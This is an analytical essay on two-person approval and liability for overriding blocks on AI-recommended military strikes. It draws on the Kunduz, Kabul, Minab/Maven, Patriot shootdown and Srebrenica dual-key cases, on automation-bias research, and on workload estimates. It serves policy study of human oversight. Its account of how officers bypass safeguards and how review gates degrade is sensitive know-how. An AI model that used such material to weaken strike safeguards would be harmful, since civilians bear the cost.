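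A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional discussion, makes a proposal close to two-person confirmation. It notes that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for commanders who act on an AI recommendation. It suggests that units require a second authority for AI-recommended strikes above a chosen level of risk, and record the model, its stated confidence and the steps taken to verify the target. A legal officer would also ask the commander whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, and the answer would be valuable evidence of what the commander knew.

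The Cove bases its review of these records on command responsibility. This basis is only partly convincing, because most mistaken strikes involve no crime by a subordinate. The records would be more useful in disciplinary cases and for proving what the commander personally knew.

Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision came about, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. A signature provides traceability. It shows that someone approved a particular strike at a particular time, but not whether that person read the evidence or believed the stated reason, or who was in the building. A prosecutor would need other evidence to prove both the intent and the unlawful attack.

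A signature cannot move criminal liability from one person to another. Typing "I accept legal responsibility" does not make a commander guilty of whatever happens, because a court can convict only if the elements of a crime are present. A colonel who pressures the commander to bomb a full hospital remains liable for ordering or inducing the crime, even if the colonel's name is not in the log.

### Charging the second approver

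The second approver's liability also depends on what he or she knew. Suppose the file contains a photograph taken that morning of patients in the courtyard, and nothing to suggest military use. If the commander and the approver both see it, understand it and agree to strike, prosecutors could charge them with committing the crime jointly. They could also charge the approver with assisting the crime, but under the Rome Statute they would then have to prove that the approver acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Another provision covers intentional contributions to a crime by a group with a common purpose. Knowing that the group intended to commit the crime can be enough under that provision, but prosecutors would have to prove that such a group existed.

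If the commander hides the photograph and the approver honestly believes the hospital is empty, only the commander is likely to be guilty. The approver might instead find the photograph, say nothing and let an honestly mistaken commander go ahead. Prosecutors could then try to rely on the Rome Statute, which covers people who commit a crime through another person, even an innocent one. They would have to show that the approver controlled the crime and did not merely fail to speak up.

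An approver who signs without opening the file is unlikely to have committed a war crime, but could be guilty of dereliction of duty under US law. The procedure should therefore state exactly what the approver must check, because neglect of a specific duty is much easier to prove than neglect of a general duty to be careful.

Pressure from a superior is rarely a legal excuse. The Rome Statute recognises duress only under a threat of imminent death or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm. A captain who knowingly approves an unlawful strike because a colonel threatens the captain's career would not qualify. This is another reason to choose approvers whom the requesting commander cannot punish.

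The approver's liability also depends on their place in the chain of command. A duty officer outside the commander's chain can refuse the strike, but cannot discipline the commander or give orders to the unit. Under Čelebići, the power to withhold a signature would probably not make that officer the commander's superior, so command responsibility would not apply. A higher officer in the same chain would face both kinds of liability. A higher officer who approved a strike in good faith and later learned that the commander had lied about the patients would have to take reasonable measures to punish the commander or refer the case to the authorities. The outside officer would normally have a duty to report the incident, but could not be convicted of the commander's crime merely for failing to punish it.

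## Does the threat of personal liability change decisions?

Before a strike on a hospital, the commander types in a name and accepts legal responsibility. Supporters of this requirement hope the threat of prosecution will deter a commander who knows there are patients inside. They also hope it will make an honest commander check the file more carefully, and that if patients die, their families will learn who decided on the strike and why. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because the threat won't deter a commander who sincerely believes the building is empty, and a family can get a full explanation without anyone going to prison.

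### Experiments on accountability

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the claim about checking in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students flew simulated flights like those in Skitka's study of pairs, with the same kind of fallible automated aid. The experimenters told most of the students that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, their speed, or how well they kept the symbol on its target, depending on the group, in an interview afterwards. A comparison group did not have to justify anything.

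Students held accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Holding them accountable for speed or tracking brought no such benefit. Accountability therefore helped only when it covered what the experimenters wanted students to get right. A commander who must answer to a general for producing 50 targets by midnight is being held accountable for speed.

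An earlier result from the same research programme suggests why accountability might help. Skitka reported that students working alone with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and that 23.1% followed all six. They guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their mistakes. Students who expect an interview have a reason to check the gauges.

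Professionals were harder to influence than students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues placed airline-style accountability demands on pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did make fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. An officer with 20 years of service may resemble these pilots more than the students. If so, requiring the officer to type a name would add little.

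In a newer experiment with an AI-based decision-support system, warning people about possible system errors made them check the evidence more intensively, but reminding others of their own responsibility did not. A message such as "this listing was wrong in four of the last ten cases" may therefore do more good on an override screen than "you are legally responsible". Wilkins notes in a thesis on accountability and automation that there is little research on the subject, because most experiments have studied people dealing with other people. No published experiment seems to have tested how soldiers decide when told that they could face prosecution for following or overriding a machine.

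The effect of accountability also depends on who will hear the explanation. In a 1999 review of accountability research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think hardest when they know in advance that they must explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. When they know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them. A commander who must explain the hospital strike to a general demanding more strikes can easily satisfy the general by approving it.

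None of these people risked prison or a lawsuit. The best evidence on real legal risk in a military setting comes from medicine. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber's *Defensive Medicine* (2019) compares patients who can sue for malpractice with patients who cannot. Active-duty US service members treated in military hospitals cannot sue, while other patients there can in some circumstances. Where patients could not sue, hospitals spent about 5% less on inpatient care, with no measurable harm to patients. So legal risk changed what doctors did, but the extra tests and treatment don't seem to have helped anyone. These suits are against the government, not the doctor, so they are only a rough comparison for a named officer who is personally liable.

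### Kunduz and Kabul

The Kunduz hospital was on the US no-strike list when the gunship attacked it in October 2015, and Médecins Sans Frontières had sent its coordinates to US forces again a few days earlier. Investigators found that no-strike lists were missing or had not been checked, and that a communications failure had cut the aircraft off from updates in flight. The charity's staff phoned US forces about ten minutes after the firing began. By the US military's account, the gunship kept firing for nearly 20 minutes after the call.

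In April 2016, US Central Command, which then oversaw operations in Afghanistan, announced action against 16 people, including a general, over the attack on a hospital. One officer lost a command and had to leave Afghanistan, and others received reprimands, formal counselling or retraining. Prosecutors charged nobody. Investigators found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Some international courts define intent more broadly.

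Families received condolence payments of $6,000 for each person killed, and the public got a redacted report that omitted the names of the people the military had punished. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent international inquiry, but neither the United States nor Afghanistan agreed to one, so the families' explanation, though fairly detailed, came from the military that had killed their relatives.

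On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone crew in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for a US aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. US forces had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed it carried a bomb. The Pentagon defended the strike at first, but admitted the mistake a week after the New York Times showed that Ahmadi had probably been loading water containers.

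Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found errors, including confirmation bias, but no violation of the law. Video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child in real time. The heads of Central Command and Special Operations Command, whose organisations were involved, recommended punishing nobody, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation.

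Said's main suggestion was to put someone in the strike cell whose job is to question the prevailing view, which is close to a second approver. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also built up its civilian-harm staff after Kabul. The strike changed procedures even though nobody went to prison or lost a rank, which is some evidence for investigating mistakes without threatening the people who made them. But former staff told ProPublica that about 90% of the civilian-harm programme had gone by the time of the war with Iran. Removing it did not require breaking any law on targeting.

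### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, by the Los Angeles Times' count. Iranian state media gave a higher toll of 168 children and 14 teachers. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

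Their accounts describe something close to a failed override procedure. According to *Culisele atacului american*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a CNN report, the targeting system carried warnings that records were years old and needed checking, and a senior officer had to approve any flagged site before it was added to the strike list. Senior commanders approved the sites anyway. Cohen writes in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that two people familiar with the decision gave "expediency" as the reason.

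Lifting the protection therefore already required a senior officer to agree, but apparently nobody outside the hurried planning effort. The system also produced a great many warnings, because the information on many targets was over ten years old. Analysts had first updated the records of missile sites, aircraft and other threats to US forces. Antena 3 reports that fixed sites, such as the naval compound beside the school, came later.

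The United States already had the evidence that would have saved the school. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Targeting staff used satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Commercial pictures from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. A civilian-harm specialist might have found those pictures, but Central Command's team of specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site or was required to.

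Nobody has reported that the commanders knew children were there. If they believed they were attacking a naval base, the threat of a murder charge gave them no reason to stop. According to these accounts, they did know that the record was old, so a penalty for approving a flagged target without a recent picture would have applied to something they knew at the time.

In September, UN investigators took a harsher view than the Pentagon had after Kunduz, finding that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* quotes their finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding does not bind any court or name a defendant, but prosecutors could use the evidence later.

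| Strike | What investigators found | Known penalties | Criminal charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | Human error, skipped checks and equipment failure | Action against 16 people, from retraining to loss of command | None |
| Kabul, 2021 | Confirmation bias and poor communication, but no breach of law | None | None |
| Minab, 2026 | Old intelligence, haste and too much reliance on AI, according to officials | None made public | None made public |

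Three notorious cases can't measure deterrence, because nobody can count the strikes that a worried officer called off. They do show what an officer could reasonably expect after an honest but careless mistake. The chance of punishment for a careless override is

*h* × *i* × *s*,

where *h* is the chance that it harms civilians, *i* the chance that investigators trace the harm to the officer, and *s* the chance that superiors then impose a penalty. With invented values of 10%, 50% and 5%, the result is one in 400.

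If military lawyers instead read one override log in five and issued a reprimand for every skipped check they found, an officer who skipped a check would have a one-in-five chance of punishment. That chance is 80 times higher, although the penalty is much smaller. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity. If that holds for officers, routine penalties for skipping checks will change more decisions than the remote prospect of a war-crimes trial.

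### AI's part in the Minab strike

US planners entered the school's site into Maven, the AI-enabled targeting system, along with other possible targets. The database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that Maven took several minutes to do work on target lists that had once taken staff hours. They said some Central Command personnel relied on it too much and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected that. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

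No public evidence shows that AI chose the school on its own (New Indian Express, *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, 2026), and nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error (Just Security). The false information was already in a database years before the war. It is not known whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list or planners would have picked it anyway. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used AI to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

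The reports also appear to conflict on whether the software warned people about old data. In one account, staff trusted it to warn them and it did not, while in the other, warnings appeared and senior commanders bypassed them. Both could be true of different people at different stages, but the difference matters for liability because someone who sees no warning, and wrongly assumes the software would have given one, has at most been careless.

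Better records might not settle every such case. Military Times reported that Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International told a congressional commission in September that the military has limited ability to determine whether AI contributes to wrongful targeting. Klasing proposed adding AI's involvement to the Pentagon's annual report on civilian casualties. Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

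### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when automated systems fail, blame tends to fall on the nearest human. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone. A person with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's examples is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. Operators took much of the blame for misreading the position of a valve that had stuck open, although the light on their panel showed only that the system had sent the command to close it.

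In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before impact but kept misclassifying her, and Uber had set the car's automatic emergency braking to stay off while the computer was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

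The named responsible officer could be in the same position. Suppose the commander has to handle 40 blocked requests in a shift, using a screen that shows only a code and a date. The Defense Intelligence Agency failed to update the listing, a contractor designed the screen, and a general set the pace. If the strike kills patients, everyone can blame the one person who typed a name. Filler describes a similar fear, that commanders will become "liability-bearing bottlenecks" while senior leaders say they lacked knowledge or control, concentrating accountability lower down.

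Filler replies that commanders stay responsible for what they delegate. This is fair to a general who chose the system and set the pace, but less fair to a captain who had 90 seconds to decide and no access to the imagery.

A better defense of the proposal is that an override is a deliberate act. The operators in Elish's cases were mostly supervising machines that failed suddenly, whereas the commander has been warned and may drop the request at no legal risk. The commander therefore has much more control than the Uber driver had in the last few seconds before the crash. But this defense holds only if the officer has the evidence, enough time and a real option to wait. If any of these is missing, the record should name the person who took it away, such as a superior who ordered approvals within two minutes. By signing, the officer should accept responsibility for the decision to override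 and the checks behind it, while the agency that maintains the database remains responsible for its own errors.

Blaming only the officers who bypassed the warnings at Minab would have a similar effect. They seem to have made a bad choice, but others had left the 2019 note in an unconnected system, cut the civilian-harm team and demanded a list of targets too long to check.

### How fear of blame affects overrides

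Fear of blame can also make people defer to machines. Eric Talbot Jensen and Carolyn Sharp, in the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, expect people to hesitate before contradicting an autonomous weapon because they fear that their own judgement is wrong. The hesitation will grow as the weapons become more accurate. An officer can partly blame the weapon for a mistake made by following it, but not for one made by contradicting it.

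Like automation bias, the threat of personal liability is harmful when it discourages operators from vetoing a strike, but mostly helpful when it discourages them from overriding a protection, because the block stays in place. Operators should therefore be personally liable for overrides but not for honest vetoes. An operator who stops a strike after seeing nurses at a window should not fear punishment for losing the target.

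Liability for overrides can still go too far. If commanders face punishment for overrides but nothing for leaving a mistaken block in place, some will never request an override, and others will use workarounds that leave no record.

Jensen and Sharp propose judging the decision to intervene by the circumstances, not by its result. An officer should bear no responsibility for a justified intervention that ended badly, but should answer for an unjustified one. This is the right standard, but it means that a commander who skipped every check and happened to hit an empty building deserves the same reprimand as one who skipped them and hit an occupied one. In practice, armed forces seldom investigate strikes that turn out well.

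Liability can even discourage checking. An officer who opens the file, finds a photograph of patients and goes ahead anyway is in more legal danger than one who never looked. Penalties for skipping a required check matter partly because they keep ignorance from being legally safer.

### Who investigates and prosecutes

All these threats depend on somebody being willing to carry them out. In the US military, commanders decide whether to bring many of the likely charges, including dereliction of duty, and they may have created the pressure the officer acted under. Since December 2023, independent military prosecutors, rather than the accused officer's commander, have decided whether to bring the most serious charges, such as murder and manslaughter. But these prosecutors report to the civilian head of their service, whom the president appoints, and few mistaken strikes would lead to charges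 that serious.

The Minab investigation shows how a command can slow an inquiry without formally blocking it. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, but the general's report went to Central Command in April and stayed there, according to Cohen. Only a handful of officers had access to the interviews with those involved, which might have helped other commanders avoid the same mistake. By early July, leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. But a US official said the independent inquiry had replaced that review and needed more time because the failures went back years.

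The Defense Intelligence Agency normally conducts that review, but it had supplied the outdated data behind the strike, according to the preliminary findings that Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes. An analyst there with an honest but unwelcome conclusion about Minab would also have remembered that the agency's previous director lost the job after an agency assessment contradicted President Trump's claims about earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites.

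The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Pentagon staff in October that the report would not appear until after the November elections at the earliest. Newsweek reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released it. A House provision in the annual defence bill would give a congressional committee the final report within 30 days of its completion. But officials describe the investigation as ongoing, and the 30 days do not start while they do. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to evade.

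Families of American soldiers faced a similar problem after an Iranian drone killed six US reservists in Kuwait on 1 March. The Army investigated and concluded that "[e]very effort was made" to prevent the deaths. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that a surviving officer had told Congress that leaders ignored warnings about the site's thin defences, and that several relatives saw no accountability in the result. The Army may be right about its own conduct, but its word was unlikely to satisfy the families.

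Independent officials inside the system can also lose their posts. The Trump administration dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025 and the top lawyers of the Army and Air Force the following month. A resolution by Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, to impeach Hegseth cited the removal of senior military lawyers and linked cuts in civilian protection to the Minab strike, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). An override log is a weaker safeguard if it goes only to lawyers whom the defense secretary can dismiss.

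Even a convicted officer may be pardoned. In November 2019 President Trump pardoned Clint Lorance, a former Army lieutenant serving 19 years for murder. Soldiers in Afghanistan had shot at three men on a motorcycle on Lorance's orders, killing two, and members of his own platoon testified against him. On the same day Trump pardoned Mathew Golsteyn, an Army major whose murder trial had not begun. An officer who expects the president to be sympathetic has less to fear from a court-martial, and soldiers have less reason to risk reporting a crime.

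Defenders of personal liability can reply that pardons for battlefield killings are rare and cover only US offences, so they do not bind a foreign or international court that has jurisdiction. A pardon also leaves the evidence intact. If the gate had sent copies of the commander's reasons, the warning and both approvals to an inspector general and the congressional armed services committees within days of the strike, the families' chance of an answer would not depend on whether one command was willing to publish a report.

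## Is there time for a second approval?

The override gate makes a commander wait while a second person studies the evidence. How much the delay matters depends on the attack. An air defence crew may have less than a minute to decide, but planners can study a fixed site for months before a war.

| Use | Typical time to decide | What a second approver can do |
|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Seconds to about a minute | Very little, so most checking has to happen beforehand |
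| Moving target | Minutes, often after hours of watching | Settle most questions while the force is still watching |
| Planned strike on a fixed site | Hours to months | Examine the evidence in full and look for more |

### Air defence and the Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Patriot tracks objects by radar and classifies them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the system went back more than 35 years, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of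 space. The Patriot works much lower, in air that friendly aircraft also use.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

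The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. They had no codes for one of the identification signals that coalition aircraft used, and the Tornado's own transponder had probably lost power without warning the airmen. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, so they were broad enough to include a descending jet. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The British board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

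A second approver beside the crew would have seen the same symbol. Bode and Watts (2021) point out in *Meaning-less Human Control* that a Patriot's control station already has two operators. The British board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft. The most useful second opinion would therefore have come from someone who had that picture, but the crew would have had to reach them over a poor radio link.

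After the loss of the Tornado, commanders tried to allow time for a second check before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused a false ballistic missile to appear on the screens. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order led directly to a launch. The interceptor searched for the missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

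The standby setting was a protection, and the director overrode it by accident. An override should therefore need its own command that no other order can trigger. The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Ricks (2004) reports in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the pilot's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the operators responsible either.

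The Air Force then required its own approval for every Patriot shot, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile can arrive before anyone gets that approval, and Hawley writes that the rule "took Patriot out of the fight". No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the Patriot mistakenly engaged two aircraft, or about one per 20,000 flights. Yet those two mistakes made up 18% of its 11 engagements. When real attacks are this rare, even a very accurate system can fire a large share of its shots at friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator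 control, better identification equipment and safe return corridors for aircraft.

Hawley trusts operator control less, because people supervise automated systems poorly and, with a badly trained crew, the system is fully automatic in practice. Hawley wants crews to expect errors and train longer on hard cases, but accepts that a mass missile attack may require automatic fire. On this evidence, a second approval during the engagement won't work when a missile is seconds away, though two people can still check the classification criteria and the choice of mode beforehand.

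A rule that operators must ask permission also offers no protection if they fire when nobody answers. In January 2020, hours after Iran attacked bases housing US troops in Iraq, an Iranian air defence operator mistook Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 for a cruise missile. According to the Iranian account that Bode and Watts relate, the operator sought authorisation, but jamming or heavy network traffic blocked the request. The operator had about ten seconds to decide and fired, killing all 176 people on board.

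A veto should need only one person, but even that can take too long. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that the first sign of trouble came from the strike group's lawyer, who noticed friendly symbols on a supposed cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

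### Moving targets

The decision to attack a moving target is often made in the last few minutes of a much longer period of surveillance. AI is making those decisions faster. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional commission that it had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes, according to Military Times. But in Kabul in 2021, US forces followed a white Toyota for about eight hours before striking it. A second approver who joined in the first hour would have had about seven hours to ask what the car was carrying.

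The gate could therefore open a file as soon as a force starts watching a protected site or vehicle, before anyone asks to strike it. In the hospital example, the duty officer could look for newer imagery while the drone crew was still counting crates.

War on the Rocks describes a harder case. An enemy commander responsible for scores of deaths is in a compound near an important cultural site. The commander is also in secret ceasefire talks and is about to leave for an unknown destination. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it should go ahead. Both can do most of this work in advance and use the last few minutes to consider whatever has changed, such as the arrival of a family.

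Preparation doesn't help with a target that appears without warning. If the approver needs fifteen minutes but has only four, the gate blocks the override and the target may escape, perhaps to attack someone.

### The dual key in Bosnia

A second approval can work badly even when there are days to decide. From 1993 to 1995, the United Nations and NATO shared control of air power in Bosnia, and the arrangement contributed to a failure to protect civilians.

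In June 1993, the UN Security Council allowed states to use air power to support UN peacekeepers in and around six "safe areas", including Srebrenica. NATO, which supplied the aircraft, agreed in August that the UN Secretary-General would have to authorise the first use of air power. Both the UN force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe also had to agree to any air strike. Close air support, which defended peacekeepers under attack, later required approval from Yasushi Akashi, the UN's civilian envoy.

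Requests had to pass through several headquarters. The Dutch battalion at Srebrenica reported to Tuzla, Tuzla to Sarajevo, and Sarajevo to Zagreb, where the force commander and Akashi had their offices. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to General Assembly Resolution 53/35 (1998)* (1999) traces what happened to the requests in July 1995:

- On 6 July, Bosnian Serb forces attacked the enclave and a tank fired at a Dutch observation post. The Dutch commander asked for close air support, and Tuzla approved. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request, believing that it did not meet the force commander's strict rule that air power was a last resort. Senior staff in Zagreb apparently agreed.
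- On 8 July, the Dutch commander seems to have asked again, with the same result. Serb forces took the post that afternoon. The UN's leaders for Bosnia were meeting in Geneva that day but did not discuss the attack, because nobody had told them how serious it was.
- On 9 July, Akashi handed authority for close air support to the force commander, General Bernard Janvier. Later that day, an aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no requests. This was technically true, because Sarajevo had turned them down.

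Janvier did not approve a request on the evening of 10 July. Aircraft dropped bombs the next afternoon, but the Serbs threatened to kill Dutch soldiers they had captured, and the UN called off further attacks. The town fell that day. Over the following days, Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 men and boys.

According to RFE/RL, David Harland, who wrote the UN's report, believed that the failure to use air power contributed "very largely" to the fall of Srebrenica and the massacre, and he blamed the UN force's command structure. Janvier told Harland that he did not think air power was effective in that terrain. Former decision-makers who met in The Hague in 2015 agreed that the dual key had hampered an effective response (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015).

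The UN also had its own troops to worry about. In documents from the National Security Archive, General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, says that Bosnian Serbs had taken peacekeepers hostage to prevent air strikes. Janvier told the Geneva meeting that the 900 troops in the enclaves were potential hostages. Unlike NATO's pilots, they could not go home after an attack. A second approver may therefore refuse a sound request because granting it would endanger the approver's own people.

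After Srebrenica, the UN removed its civilian envoy from decisions on air strikes. On 26 July, the Secretary-General gave Janvier the authority to approve them, and Janvier could also delegate authority for close air support to Smith in Sarajevo. The UN moved peacekeepers out of some exposed positions. On 28 August, a mortar attack killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo. Smith, who held the UN key while Janvier was away, agreed to air strikes, and NATO began a large bombing campaign two days later.

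The dual key still existed when that campaign began, so it cannot fully explain the earlier inaction. By August, governments were more willing to fight, and fewer peacekeepers were within the Serbs' reach. But the number of headquarters that the Dutch commander's requests had to pass through clearly mattered. If each of four levels forwards 80% of the sound requests it receives, only about 41% get through. An override request should go straight to one approver with the power to grant it, and a superior should see every refusal.

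Bosnia also shows that refusing an attack can lead to civilian deaths. Suppose the crates at the hospital hold mortar rounds, and the men are about to shell a crowded market. Refusing the override protects any patients still in the building but leaves people in the market exposed. The approver should weigh both dangers and explain any refusal in writing.

Someone must also be able to demand an explanation. IWPR's *Srebrenica's Unanswered Question* reports that Hans van Mierlo, the Dutch foreign minister at the time of the massacre, said Janvier and Akashi had both refused to testify to the Dutch parliament. The parliament knew who had held the UN's key but could not make either man explain how he had used it.

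### A thousand targets in a day

Even if each review is short, there may be too many of them. War on the Rocks divides the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign by a reported 1,000 strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. This assumes that one team made every decision in turn. With 50 teams working in parallel, each decision could take 72 minutes, and planners may have chosen many of the targets before the war. The pace may also have slowed after the first day. A Pentagon official's sworn statement, quoted in Just Security, refers to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, or about 500 a day, though the two figures may count different things.

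Reporting on Gaza describes review times more directly. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 published intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the officers knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine targets independently. If the officers' account is right, a second officer doing the same 20-second check would have caught almost none of the remaining errors.

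For overrides alone, the load is easy to estimate. If there are *N* targets, a share *b* needs an override, and *k* people each spend *t* hours on every request, the load in person-hours is

*N* × *b* × *k* × *t*.

The table assumes 1,000 targets and two people who each spend 15 minutes on every target. The last column also assumes that a second approver can review carefully for six hours a day.

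| Share of targets needing an override | Requests | Total person-hours | Second approvers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 30% | 300 | 150 | 13 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 500 | 42 |

These averages assume that requests arrive evenly through the day. If 20 requests arrive over two hours and only one approver is on duty, the last will wait almost three hours before anyone opens it, while three approvers could keep up. A force should have enough approvers on duty for its busiest hours, or tired officers may approve everything just to clear the queue.

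Whether the share is closer to 2% or 30% depends largely on data quality. Before the Minab strike, for instance, so many records were out of date that a check for old information could have blocked hundreds of targets. Removing that check would shorten the queue, but it would also remove the warning that a target's record is out of date.

It would be better to do the work before a war begins, since most fixed sites are in the database long before then. Two people could clear 300 doubtful entries in about two working weeks, and the approver would then need to look again only if something had changed. Even if all 300 requests came on the first day, 19 people could do the 150 person-hours of work in one eight-hour shift, which is not much for a force able to strike 1,000 targets.

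AI could also speed up the reviews. A War on the Rocks article suggests using it to find relevant precedents and to argue against proposed strikes. If AI cut each person's work from 15 minutes to five, the load at 30% would fall from 150 hours to 50. But the article warns that questioning an AI's reasoning can use up the time it saves.

### Shortcuts and how they spread

Two people can approve some overrides in advance, so that nobody has to find a second approver in the middle of an attack. Suppose a Patriot battery is blocked from firing into a corridor reserved for returning aircraft. Two officers could agree before the battle that the battery may fire there at an object moving far faster than any aircraft can.

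Advance approvals are easy to write too broadly. The British board thought the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq actually had. A busy targeting staff might likewise approve overrides for "any listed hospital with fighters inside". Most requests to strike a hospital would then never reach a second person. An advance approval should specify the kind of target, the area and an end date. It should also lapse after a set number of uses, so that two people have to review it again.

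Giving the approver a deadline of, say, 20 minutes would also limit delay. But because the gate treats no answer as a refusal, an approver who does not want to offend a colonel or be held responsible for a strike can leave the file unopened, and this may become the usual way to refuse. If it does, commanders will bypass the gate or demand that silence count as consent. An unanswered request should therefore pass to another duty officer halfway through that time, and the log should record who failed to open it.

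That kind of deadline does not suit missile defence, because there would be no defence if nobody replied. For such cases, an emergency release could let one commander override a block immediately and justify it afterwards.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fired under an exception of this sort. According to the Defense Science Board, Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The exception depended on how the target was classified, and that classification was wrong, so the exception did not protect the Tornado.

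Emergency releases can also become routine because they are quicker. Suppose a force makes 20 overrides a day, four of them in real emergencies. If commanders label a quarter of the other 16 as urgent, half of the day's eight emergency releases will not be for real emergencies. Officers who see colleagues get faster decisions this way will probably copy them.

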